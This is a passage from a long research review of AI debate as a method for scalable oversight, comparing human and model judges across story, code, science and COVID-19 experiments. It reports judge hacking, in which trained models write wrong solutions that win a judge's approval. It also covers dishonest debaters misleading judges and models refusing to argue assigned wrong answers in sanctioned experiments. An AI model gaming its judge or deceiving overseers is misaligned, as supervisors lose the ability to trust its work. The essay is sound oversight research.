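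In consultancy, by contrast, selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and the judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training on human ratings, which had already made them good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve. The result would be expected if judges of consultancies had been detecting dishonesty partly by how clumsy the arguments were.

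In debates, something made up for any cues that disappeared, most likely better evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes and invented fewer. When Khan and colleagues ran debates without quotes, accuracy fell. Removing quotes should have done little harm if the judge had mainly gone by how the prose sounded.

All of these trends come from language models acting as judges. The direction was the same with three different judge models, but models respond to some cues that matter less to people. The models preferred longer arguments, so the researchers had to limit the length. The models also sometimes changed their verdict when the same arguments appeared in a different order, but people showed little of this order bias when they judged debates. In the main experiment with human judges, the experts were always GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 candidates, so it couldn't show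 how people's accuracy changes as debaters improve.

In a rough comparison from NYU's results, human judges were more accurate in debates between skilled people (84%) than in debates between copies of GPT-4 (78%), but less accurate with skilled human consultants (74%) than with GPT-4 consultants (80%). Michael and colleagues interpret this as the same pattern, in which better debaters help the judge and better consultants make the judge less accurate. I would put little weight on it, because neither difference is statistically significant and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

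Choosing among candidates is also a mild form of practice, because it can only find arguments the model was already fairly likely to write. GPT-4-Turbo's rating stopped rising beyond 16 candidates. The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the instructions and using the most tempting wrong answers, but a debater inclined to concede doesn't test a judge very severely.

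### Learning to exploit the judge

Training can go further than selection because it changes what a model is likely to write. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* measured a debater's skill by how often it beat versions of itself from other stages of training. A model judge became more accurate as that skill increased, which extends Khan and colleagues' result from selection to training.

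Later experiments show that models trained without an opponent can learn to write wrong solutions that look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems using only a model's judgement of whether a solution looked correct. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct solutions stayed at 20%. This is *judge hacking*, in which models learn to win the judge's approval in ways unrelated to correctness.

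Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares training with and without an opponent, also on mathematics. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts serve as the reward. When one model trained alone, the judge's reward kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and fell. When two models argued against each other, accuracy improved along with the reward. *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise reports that model judges agreed with false answers far more often in full consultancies than in debates.

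Judge hacking can happen even when a debater faces an opponent. In the mathematics case that Carro and colleagues mention, it happened while accuracy rose. "Accuracy" can refer to the debaters' solutions or to the judge's verdicts, and the solutions could improve while the verdicts get worse. Suppose one model proposes a solution and a critic earns a reward whenever the judge rejects it. The critic gains by attacking correct solutions as harshly as wrong ones, and if harsh language sways the judge, the verdicts get worse. The proposer still has a reason to give its best solution, because that is the one most likely to be accepted.

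The NYU debaters were assigned their answers and had no solutions of their own to improve, so the experiment could measure only the judge's verdict. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, distinguishes the higher accuracy that supervisors can now get from the larger goal of training models to be robustly truthful.

People may also be easier to exploit than these experiments with older models suggest. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A judge who hears only one consultant this persuasive has good reason to worry. In a debate, both sides can be equally persuasive, so the risk depends on whether persuasive skill helps the wrong answer more than the right one. Khan and colleagues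 found that it helped the right answer more, but they measured this with model judges and much weaker debaters.

### Is catching a lie only a cue?

Treating a caught lie as a mere cue may seem unfair. Michael and colleagues describe debate as a search for conflicts between claims and evidence, with the judge rejecting the conflicting claims. On this view, a judge who sides against an exposed liar is using debate as intended.

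That is right when the debater's answer depended on the lie. If a debater says that Hollis, the vet, sold one of the missing calves, and the opponent shows that he gave it to the widow, the case that Hollis wanted a profit loses some of its support, and the judge learns something about his motive. A lie about the name of Hollis's dog would only be a cue, because the name has no bearing on his motive.

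A debate about the story *Stalemate in Space* shows how relying on such a cue can mislead a judge. The question was whether an officer named Perat trusts or manipulates Evelyn, a woman who has deceived him. The honest debater, defending the answer that he trusts her, claimed that another woman had shot Evelyn's father. The opponent called this a lie and quoted passages suggesting that only Perat and Evelyn were on the balcony. The judge rightly rejected the claim, but also went from 67% to 99% on the wrong answer. That was too large a change, because who fired the gun hardly settles whether Perat trusted Evelyn. She had come to his compound under a false identity and might have fired to protect it.

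A cue can also help by directing the judge to evidence. In the consultancy about changelings, the judge asked a dishonest consultant to fill a gap between two quotes. The consultant quoted the words at either end of the gap and left out the middle. The judge noticed and demanded the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", which were relevant to the question. The judge's confidence in the consultant's answer fell from 65% to 40% after the incomplete reply, which also contained new information about convict labour, and to 10% after the consultant supplied the missing words.

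An exposed lie remains useful to judges facing better debaters only if the dishonest side needed to tell it. Suppose judges catch a falsehood from 40% of dishonest debaters and 10% of honest ones. If a judge catches one debater in a falsehood, and nothing else distinguishes the two sides, there is an 80% chance that this debater is the dishonest one. If dishonest debaters learn to avoid unnecessary lies, and judges catch only 10% of them too, catching a debater in a falsehood no longer helps the judge identify the dishonest one. A lie is harder to avoid when the wrong answer depends on it, as when the answer is a number that the text contradicts.

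A debater can defend many wrong answers without lying, by selecting true statements that mislead, so the judge has no lie to detect. In the dispute about Pashkov, for example, the dishonest debater relied on something Pashkov really says.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies or given up too easily, which would make the judges look better than they were. This is hard to check from the transcripts, because the reader has to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

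## Judges who lack the skill rather than the text

The judges in the NYU debates faced only an information gap, so once a debater quoted the right passage, they could understand it without help. OpenAI's physics debates were the first to test judges with a skill gap, but the team did not publish the judges' accuracy.

### Non-programmers judging code

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a later attempt by members of the NYU group to test whether debate works when the debaters understand a whole subject that the judge doesn't. The judges had no programming experience. Each question showed them a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one real and one made up by GPT-4. Language models argued for the answers, and the judges could question them and use a search engine.

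The team also ran consultancies, partly to check that the gap in expertise was wide enough for a dishonest expert to exploit. If dishonest consultants rarely fooled the judges, an opponent would have little to correct.

All five participants had already worked on Khan and colleagues' debates. In each of two pilots, every judge decided two debates and two consultancies. The first pilot used questions from HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming problems, and the second used questions from APPS, which is much harder.

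| | First pilot (GPT-4 Turbo) | Second pilot (Claude 3 Opus) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the correct answer, debates | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability on the correct answer, consultancies | 82% | 70% |

Across both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three, even if all 40 sessions were independent. They weren't, because the same few people answered the same few questions. So the pilots don't show that debate was worse than consultancy, much less that it was better.

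The results imply that none of the seven dishonest consultants in the two pilots fooled a judge. In the second pilot, judges put an average of 65.6% on the correct answer when the consultant was honest and 87.5% when the consultant was dishonest. Those figures give the overall 70% only if eight of the ten consultants were honest. Two probabilities that average 87.5% must both be at least 75%, so neither dishonest consultant succeeded. The same arithmetic gives five honest and five dishonest consultants in the first pilot, where judges were right every time. In the NYU experiment, where people argued about hidden stories, dishonest consultants succeeded 40% of the time.

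Most of the judges' seven published explanations cite cues in how the debaters or consultants argued. In one case, the function counted sentences beginning with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The dishonest consultant claimed that the result was 1 and, when pressed for a reason, appealed to interpretation and metaphor, which the judge took as a sign that it had no evidence. Other judges turned against debaters who contradicted themselves or mistakenly argued for the opponent's answer. In the second pilot, a judge hesitantly trusted a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. The consultant was right, but a dishonest consultant that kept repeating the same evidence would have made the same impression.

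Two of the explanations include real checks. One judge worked through the computation step by step and arrived at one of the two answers. Another noticed that a consultant had claimed that 14 is less than 5, an error a judge can spot without knowing any programming.

For some of the easy questions, a single explanation could give any patient person the skill they lacked. One function counts the palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below 12, with separate totals for even and odd ones. Once this has been explained, the judge can list 2, 4, 6 and 8, then 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and choose "(4, 6)" over "[10, 2]" without help from either debater.

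Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot concerned a less straightforward function. It looks like a routine for writing a number in another base, and the input was the number 8 and base 3. The options were 22 and 222. In base 3, 8 is written as 22, but the published function returns 222 because it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. A judge who learns what such routines are for and carefully checks the conversion will confirm 22 and be wrong about this function. The team didn't explain the two errors, so this may not be what happened. But the example shows that a judge without the skill may not know which check bears on the question, a danger that hardly arises with stories in plain English.

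### Why the code debates disappointed

The team stopped the project mainly because the models were bad at lying. On the easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo stayed vague and wouldn't commit to particular values of the variables, whatever the instructions. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone. Even without such hints, it often refused to defend an answer it knew to be wrong, or changed sides mid-debate. It did this less on the harder questions, but the honest debater also made many more mistakes on those.

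To help the models, the researchers gave each one a line-by-line record of what the function does when it runs. The dishonest side received a version that another copy of Claude had altered to support the wrong output. Both sides still made obvious errors. The researchers also gave honest and dishonest models identical instructions, because separate instructions had led to differences in style that a judge could have used to tell them apart.

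They don't regard the pilots as a negative result for debate, which seems fair, because an experiment in which liars expose themselves can't show whether an opponent would have exposed them. For the same reason, though, the judges' 80% accuracy in debates isn't evidence that debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill. The pilots also had no naive baseline to show how well the judges would have done alone.

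More skilled dishonest debaters would fix most of these problems, but judges would still have trouble with the search engine. A dishonest debater could in principle invent rules for Python, such as that the function "sorted" puts the largest number first, and apply them consistently. A judge who can't program can catch this only by looking up the real rule. The judges searched about one to two times per session on average, and not very well. Several times they searched only for the name of a variable, which the programmer had chosen freely and which means nothing outside that function.

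A reader of the post suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for. An honest debater could then direct the judge to the relevant page of the documentation, much as a debater at NYU directed the judge to a passage in the story. The judge would still have to understand the page. The researchers had hoped that very specific searches like this would settle disputes, but that didn't happen.

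### Ten unfamiliar discoveries

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had more judges and much more capable debaters. Its questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each judge read only one debate and answered before and after reading it.

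The 92 judges in the main experiment started at 41.3% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because of how the researchers built the questions. On each topic, a judge could hold a true or a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft have or haven't existed. Anyone who held the false belief was likely to prefer the false statement about a detail of the topic. The researchers balanced the sample so that roughly half the judges began with the false belief.

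| General belief at the start | Judges | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All judges | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The overall rise was statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for the number of tests in the study). But after the debate the judges gave 53 correct verdicts out of 92 (57.6%), only seven more than expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval, about 47% to 67%, includes 50%, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that the judges were better than chance after the debate. Those who began with the false belief were still wrong more often than right.

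The experiment does give good evidence that the debates moved judges toward the right statement. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, which was 35% of those who started out wrong. Four switched the other way, or 11% of those who started out right. If hearing both sides had merely unsettled the judges, the two rates would have been similar. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

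In two other conditions of the same study, people read a debate and answered the question again before discussing it with anyone. Combining these with the main experiment gives a larger sample of 324 judges, counting from the reported percentages. They were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. The second figure is clearly above chance, and the gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the main experiment's sixteen.

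In consultancy, where 80 judges each questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. In debates, confidence rose from 58% to 68%. The study doesn't prove that debate is better than consultancy, because chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in final accuracy (57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy) about one time in four.

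Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned anything they could use elsewhere. Another 89 judges read a debate about one detail and then answered a question about a different detail of the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the earlier question and 58.4% on the later one. The p-value of 1.0 comes from comparing 58.4% with a coin toss, and the correction for multiple tests raised it to the maximum, so it isn't strong evidence of no effect. The confidence interval, from 49% to 67%, is consistent with a substantial benefit or with none.

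The researchers think the benefit probably carried over, because these judges finished about as accurate as those who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the comparison can't show whether all of the benefit carried over or very little of it.

Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with about 61% of the whole group in that analysis. Combining judges' answers also helped somewhat. The majority answer of three people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time. Letting judges talk to each other first did not improve accuracy. In groups made up only of people, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% during the discussion, while average confidence rose by five points.

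### A gap in knowledge more than in skill

These judges lacked facts about the topics, but it is less clear that they lacked the skill to understand them. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or supported research into them and then lost interest. Both statements are easy to understand, and someone who remembers Concorde already knows most of the answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are structurally simple and are difficult because the content is unfamiliar, not because they require long reasoning. No experts checked the statements.

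The judges couldn't check the debaters' claims against a source, because the debaters had no hidden text to quote and the researchers told participants not to consult outside sources. When the models disagreed about a date or an experiment, the judge had only their assertions to go on, unless the judge happened to know better or could find an inconsistency.

The opening round of the Concorde debate shows how little a search for inconsistencies may help. The honest debater wrote that the ban came in 1973 and that Concorde's commercial flights began in 1976, but also that the ban had constrained a functioning market. The dishonest debater argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who compared the dates would find a real mistake on the honest side, since no such market existed in 1973, but the mistake doesn't affect the answer. To discount it, the judge has to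 weigh the argument as well as check its steps, which requires some idea of how a ban on a coming aircraft could harm its prospects.

### Judges who already have an opinion

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), used a subject on which people had strong opinions. It recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. One of the claims they judged was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking airborne bacteria and viruses. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants. The models had reference sources that the judges didn't see, so there was an information gap as well. Judges could ask questions over three rounds.

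Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The 15.2-point advantage reported for judges with mainstream views is the difference in final accuracy between the two methods, not the improvement from debate. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges and raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics wasn't statistically significant.

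The published abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

Rahman and colleagues split the consultancies by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge had agreed with it beforehand. By their figures, judges were correct in about 84% of sessions with an honest consultant and 37% of those with a dishonest one. Of the 140 judgements that were right before a session with a dishonest consultant, half were wrong afterwards. By the NYU team's own standard, this makes the experiment a much better test than the code debates.

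| Dishonest consultant | Subject | Sessions in which the judge ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden stories | 40% |
| GPT-4 | Hidden stories | 13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus | Code | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | COVID-19 | 63% |

The last row includes people who already believed the wrong answer before the session, so it doesn't measure only deception. Still, GPT-4o could clearly mislead these judges, and having a second copy argue the other side protected many of them. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

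Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies, though still not well enough to be very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, and a good deal worse after consultancies, scoring 0.335.

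A strong opinion is a different obstacle from missing skill. A sceptic may understand what a study of masks found and still refuse to believe it. Someone who doesn't know what a variable is can't tell which output of a function is right, even with an open mind. The COVID-19 results are encouraging about sceptics but provide much less evidence about people who lack the skill to judge.

### Whether a hidden story is a fair substitute

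Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this issue in an online discussion of Khan and colleagues' study. He liked the work but thought its summary claimed too much. He argued that when debaters can read a story that the judge can't, the experiment in effect models a judge who is as clever as the debaters but less informed. Future AI systems might know more than their supervisors, but they might also reason better. He wanted to see debates in which a weaker judge had access to all the same information as the debaters, with the results compared to how well that judge did alone. He also knew of negative results in other subjects, and thought readers should conclude that the researchers had found a case where debate works, not that they had picked an interesting task and seen debate succeed.

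Dan Valentine, a co-author of the study, largely agreed. He said the team had started with debates in which nothing was hidden and had given up after a few weeks. Models weaker than GPT-4 judged too poorly to benefit. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript mostly added noise on questions GPT-4 could already answer, and on the others the debaters couldn't produce valid arguments. He didn't consider this strong evidence against debate, because debate isn't meant for a model judging its equals. He thought hiding the text was a good stand-in for a gap in ability until there was a model clearly better than GPT-4.

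Valentine also proposed a test that could change his mind about debate. Once GPT-5 existed, it should debate with GPT-4 as the judge and no hidden information, on tasks where GPT-5 alone does much better than GPT-4. If GPT-4 did no better with the debates than without them, he would count that against debate.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with models as judges. They used nine tasks, including questions about mathematics, logic, images and articles hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a hidden article and made little or no difference on the other tasks. Even with hidden articles, debate didn't do as well as showing the judge the article.

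Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who learns nothing from a debate can still do better than one whom a consultant has misled. The same problem applies to the COVID-19 study, where consultancy reduced the mainstream judges' correct verdicts by a net total of about 17 in 227 sessions. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that their model judges may have been held back by training that prepared them to answer questions but not to judge arguments.

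Later work with model judges on code and logic suggests that the judge's ability matters a great deal. Elasky and Nakasako at first found no meaningful advantage for debate over consultancy when small models judged coding problems and visual puzzles. With stronger models, *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports gains of roughly 14 to 16 points for three pairs of debater and judge and almost none for two others, on a score that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight. Debate helped when the judge tried to verify a criticism, but not when it accepted the criticism on the critic's authority, as less capable judges tended to do.

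Carro and colleagues came close to running the test Valentine had proposed. GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with nothing hidden from it. Its accuracy went from 86.4% to 84.8%, which isn't a significant change. The result is mildly discouraging but inconclusive, because GPT-4o already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve, and the study didn't measure how well the debaters would have answered alone.

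### What the quotes were doing

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after debates about hidden stories. Debate added about ten points with the unfamiliar discoveries and about seven with COVID-19. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in their judges, debaters and debate length. The most likely reason the gain was so much larger with hidden stories is that debaters could give the judge verified quotes, which the judge could read and trust.

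This suggests that judges in the earlier successes relied mainly on checking steps, and that the opponent helped them find the passage to check. They also had to weigh arguments to some extent, since a judge has to see how a passage bears on the question. But judges of the discoveries could also weigh arguments in plain English, and they had nothing to verify and gained far less.

Cues that a debater is lying are harder to rule out as an explanation for the story debate results. They don't depend on a hidden text, so if they were the reason, one might expect them to help judges about as much in the discovery debates. But Claude Opus 4.5 probably lies more smoothly than GPT-4 Turbo and may have given fewer cues. The code debates show that people can judge very well from cues alone when the liars are clumsy.

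An experiment could separate these explanations by adapting a comparison that Kenton and colleagues made with models. They used difficult science questions from the GPQA dataset in two versions, one in which the debaters could quote from an article explaining the answer and one with no article. Laypeople and people trained in the relevant science could judge debates of both kinds. If quotes helped the scientists much more than the laypeople, the earlier success would have depended on judges being able to understand the evidence as soon as they saw it. If quotes helped both groups equally, a judge could apparently use a quote without the training to understand its subject.

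## Questions whose answer depends on the whole

If judges of the story debates were right mainly because they could read and trust a decisive passage, their success depended on the story containing one. Holistic questions have no such passage, so the NYU results are evidence about them only if some of the debated questions were holistic, or if debaters can help judges answer holistic questions as they did the others.

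### How much text the questions needed

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) asked 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions that draw on several parts of it. Other people then read the text without a time limit, answered the questions, and estimated how much of the text a reader needs for each one. The table gives their estimates for easy questions and for hard ones, which most people failed to answer when they had 45 seconds to search the text.

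| Text needed | Hard questions | Easy questions | Questions that probably belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% | What city is Temple-Tracy in? |
| A long paragraph or two | 55.2% | 52.2% | Why does Joseph lie about the water supply? |
| At least a third of the text, or most or all of it | 26.1% | 21.7% | How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew? What is the tone like throughout the story? |

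The example questions are real, but Pang and colleagues sort them by type of reasoning rather than by these labels, so their placement in the table is a guess.

Hard and easy questions got similar ratings, which suggests that people under time pressure failed mostly because the answer was hard to find, not because it depended on more of the text.

Michael and colleagues used only hard questions and dropped those that the raters thought needed just a sentence or two of the text to answer. If the remaining ratings are typical, about two-thirds of the debated questions needed a long paragraph or two, and about a third needed more. The NYU group's instructions to GPT-4 similarly describe the questions as meant to be hard to answer from a small quote, though occasionally a quote would be enough.

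The raters barely agreed on how much text a question needed, however. Median Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was only 0.12 for these ratings, compared with 0.71 for the answers to the questions. One reason may be that the label mixes how much text a question needs with how spread out that text is. A question that needs three sentences from three distant scenes might count as needing a few sentences or as needing most of the story.

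If judges did worse on questions that needed more text, that would suggest debate has trouble with holistic questions. Michael and colleagues report accuracy for all their questions together, not by label, and so do Khan and colleagues in their main results. Someone could still compare accuracy by label for NYU, because the group released its data and had labels for individual questions, but the test would be weak. If about 50 of the 154 debates concerned questions that needed at least a third of the text, accuracy would have to differ by about 12 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Unreliable labels would also make any real difference look smaller.

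### Local questions or compressed answers

The average NYU debate revealed 3.5% of the story, about 970 characters or 170 words. One explanation is that the questions could be answered from specific lines, which the debaters found. Another is that the debaters understood the whole story and chose a few passages that conveyed that understanding.

*L-Eval* (2023), a collection of tests for language models that read long texts, supports the view that the questions were local. Its creators checked 202 QuALITY questions about 20 long stories and found that most could be answered from extracted paragraphs, though they don't give an exact share. They therefore wrote some new questions that need the entire text, such as how many sentences the story has.

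Pang and colleagues concluded that excerpts aren't enough to answer their questions, which they said require reasoning over the full text. They gave language models up to 300 words of each text, made up of the sentences most similar to the correct answer. The best model chose correctly among four options 78.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for people who had read the full text. But the models were weak at reading comprehension by later standards, so the gap could be due to the models and not to the missing text. The 78.3% is also hard to interpret, because a model could score well just by picking the option that most resembled the selected sentences.

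The researchers also classified 500 of the questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. About 28% required interpretation beyond what the story states, and only 2% required a number as the answer. Questions of interpretation seem more likely to depend on the whole text, but the researchers classified them without reading the full texts, so they couldn't tell whether one revealing line would be enough to answer them.

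A later experiment with a language model fits the idea of compression better. *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) replaced texts averaging 4,122 words with summaries averaging 650, then let the model look up a few pages of the original. With up to six pages, the model answered about 87% of QuALITY questions correctly, so a summary of the whole and a handful of passages are enough for most of the questions. But the model saw far more than an NYU judge did. Even with a limit of two pages, it took in more than a quarter of the text.

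NYU's judges got something like a summary too, because the debaters described the plot in their own words. They wrote about 2,600 characters of their own prose per debate (estimated by multiplying the averages), nearly three times as much as they quoted. The software verified only the quotes, so the judge had to take the rest on trust or rely on the other debater to correct it.

The debate about why the spy Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans shows how summary and quotes can work together. His remark about favouring trouble near the United States comes 27% of the way through the story, he plants the Cubans' invoice in the stolen car at 49%, and an official reports finding it at 78%. The two passages about the invoice are about twenty words each. NYU's software listed all the quotes in story order. One reason the judge gave for the verdict was that the honest debater's evidence came later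 than the opponent's, which the judge took to mean that it was the final twist.

The debater had to know the whole plot to see that those two sentences mattered, but the judge only had to understand how they fit together. The question isn't holistic, because a small set of passages settles it, even though they come from distant parts of the story. Many of the NYU questions may be like this. If so, they are better evidence about finding and connecting scattered clues than about judging a story as a whole.

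### What two fixed answers change

The NYU group and Khan and colleagues both gave judges two answers, one of them correct. Offering only two answers can turn a question that depends on the whole text into one that depends on only part of it.

One QuALITY question asks what a character named Russell fears most. A reader answering without options has to compare all of his fears. The correct option is being lost and alone, and one of the wrong options is living forever. A judge choosing between those two only has to compare two fears. If the story had a line in which Russell hopes to live forever, the judge could reject that option and answer correctly without learning anything about his other fears.

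The same could happen in the invented story about Hollis, the vet who leaves eleven calves off his list to protect a widow. Suppose the wrong answer is that he miscounted, and the honest debater quotes a sentence in which he counts forty-two animals and remembers the number. The judge can then rule out a mistake, which leaves only the correct answer about the widow, even though the judge has seen no evidence that Hollis cares about her.

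This only works because the experimenters guarantee that one of the options is right. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, so refuting one answer doesn't show that the other is true.

The experimenters made elimination harder by using the wrong answer that most raters had found tempting. A tempting answer usually has some support in the text, and careful readers may soon reject one that a single line contradicts. But the raters agreed little about which wrong answer was most tempting (a median alpha of 0.21), so some may have been easy to eliminate. The NYU study has no count of the debates decided by elimination.

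Elimination doesn't help a judge when the wrong answer is the denial of the right one. If the question is whether Hollis is a good man, neither answer is specific enough for a single line of the text to contradict it.

### Errors that came from the questions

Michael and colleagues traced some of the wrong verdicts to the questions. Of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, three (13%) had a bad question, one that assumed something false or whose marked answer was plainly wrong. In two (8%), the question depended on a slight difference in meaning. In one (4%), the answer was implicit, and finding it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. The categories can overlap.

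The researchers blamed bad questions for only three wrong verdicts in 154 debates, fewer than the debaters' ratings would suggest. From those ratings, they estimated that even an ideal judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time, because some marked answers were wrong or open to dispute. That would mean 11 or 12 wrong verdicts. Judges probably did better because they could often guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

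Of these categories, implicit answers come closest to holistic questions, and they contributed to only one wrong verdict. Either judges handled such questions well or the experiment included few of them. There is reason to suspect it included few, because the group kept only questions that everyone who read the story without a time limit had answered correctly. This removes questions with faulty answers, but also questions of interpretation on which careful readers disagree. An experiment needs an answer key, and the more a question depends on a reader's overall impression, the harder it is to establish one.

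### Checking one step without seeing the rest

Judges in the QuALITY experiments read the whole debate, so even when a verdict depended on one passage, they knew what that passage was supposed to prove. The closest test of checking steps in isolation is Ought's 2020 experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which each judgement covered only one step of an argument.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, which the expert judged true or false with at least 90% confidence. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and each of those with quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

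Some participants saw the main claim, the smaller claims and the opposing quotes, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the smaller claims were. Others saw one smaller claim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely that claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

With the best settings for combining the estimates, this procedure was right about 34 of 49 claims (69%). It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The researchers chose the settings after seeing the results, and the three other settings they reported scored 67%, 59% and 55%. They also tried shorter arguments that went straight from the quotes to the main claim. The best score for these was 65%, too close to 69% to show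 that dividing the argument into more steps helped.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. Under one of the settings, the procedure rejected 12 true claims. In six of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, so a short argument couldn't make it convincing. Ought gives the example of a paragraph describing the daily humiliations of a film's heroine. No single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is positive, so cutting it into quotes loses what a reader would learn from it.

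The same problem could help an expert defending a false claim. One expert had to argue that a film features a group of high-school activists, which was false, and quoted "kids" and "brats" from the review. Ebert had used those words for immature adults. The evidence for this was spread through the review, which mentions, for example, that one activist is a college graduate. The other expert couldn't fit enough of it into 200 characters of quotes.

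A debater could have dealt with that claim easily by saying that one of the activists had finished college and quoting the line. The second expert could only quote, not explain, so the experiment probably underestimates what a debate would achieve. In other ways it may be too favourable, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims, were told to choose ones that suited short arguments, and stayed close to what the reviews said. Even so, true claims with diffuse evidence often failed. The researchers expected larger arguments to help, but didn't test any.

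### Whether the success carries over

A critic could argue that the NYU results give us no reason to expect judges to be right about holistic questions. On this argument, the judges were right because a few passages settled the debates and they could check those passages, whereas a few passages can't settle a holistic question.

The claim that a few passages settled the debates rests mainly on the 3.5% figure. The strongest objection is that this figure measures how much the judges saw, not how much the answer depended on. For example, a doctor who has read a patient's entire file may justify a diagnosis with two test results. Michael and colleagues took the small share as a good sign because it suggests that debate could answer questions about bodies of knowledge far too large for a judge to read. That hope is reasonable when the expert's conclusion can be justified this briefly, as it could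 for the Pashkov question and, according to *L-Eval*, can for most QuALITY questions.

It is less clear that judges were right because they could check the passages. A quote proves only that certain words are in the story, and the judge still has to work out what they show about the question. In the Pashkov debate, the judge did this by putting events in order and recognising a twist. A judge who can do that with three scenes may be able to do it with ten, but also needs to know that the scenes are a fair sample. A biased selection can distort a verdict more when the verdict depends more on the overall balance of the story.

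A debate may be able to settle a holistic question even though, by definition, no small set of passages can. For instance, the number of sentences in a story depends on every part of it, but two debaters who disagree about the total can halve the story repeatedly, as in the example of counting primes, until they disagree about only a few lines. The honest debater may also have many separate pieces of evidence for a conclusion that would still hold if some of them contained errors. Such an argument is stable in the sense that Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol requires.

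These replies work when both sides agree how the parts combine, as they do when adding up a total or counting a majority. Nobody has a comparable rule for deciding what ten scenes reveal about a character. Michael and colleagues raise a related worry about their own results. Their debaters could justify an answer with a few claims based on the text, but there may be no such short justification for knowledge of very complex patterns or knowledge drawn from many examples, such as expert intuition, knowledge of a language and practical know-how. The physicists in OpenAI's debates had the same difficulty when they knew an answer from experience but couldn't give the steps. Michael and colleagues suggest testing debate on questions of this kind or finding other ways to draw out the knowledge.

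So the critic is right that the NYU debates provide little evidence about holistic questions, but hasn't shown that debate would fail on them. Debate's success there probably depends on whether the pattern can be stated in words that an opponent could refute, as a harder case shows.

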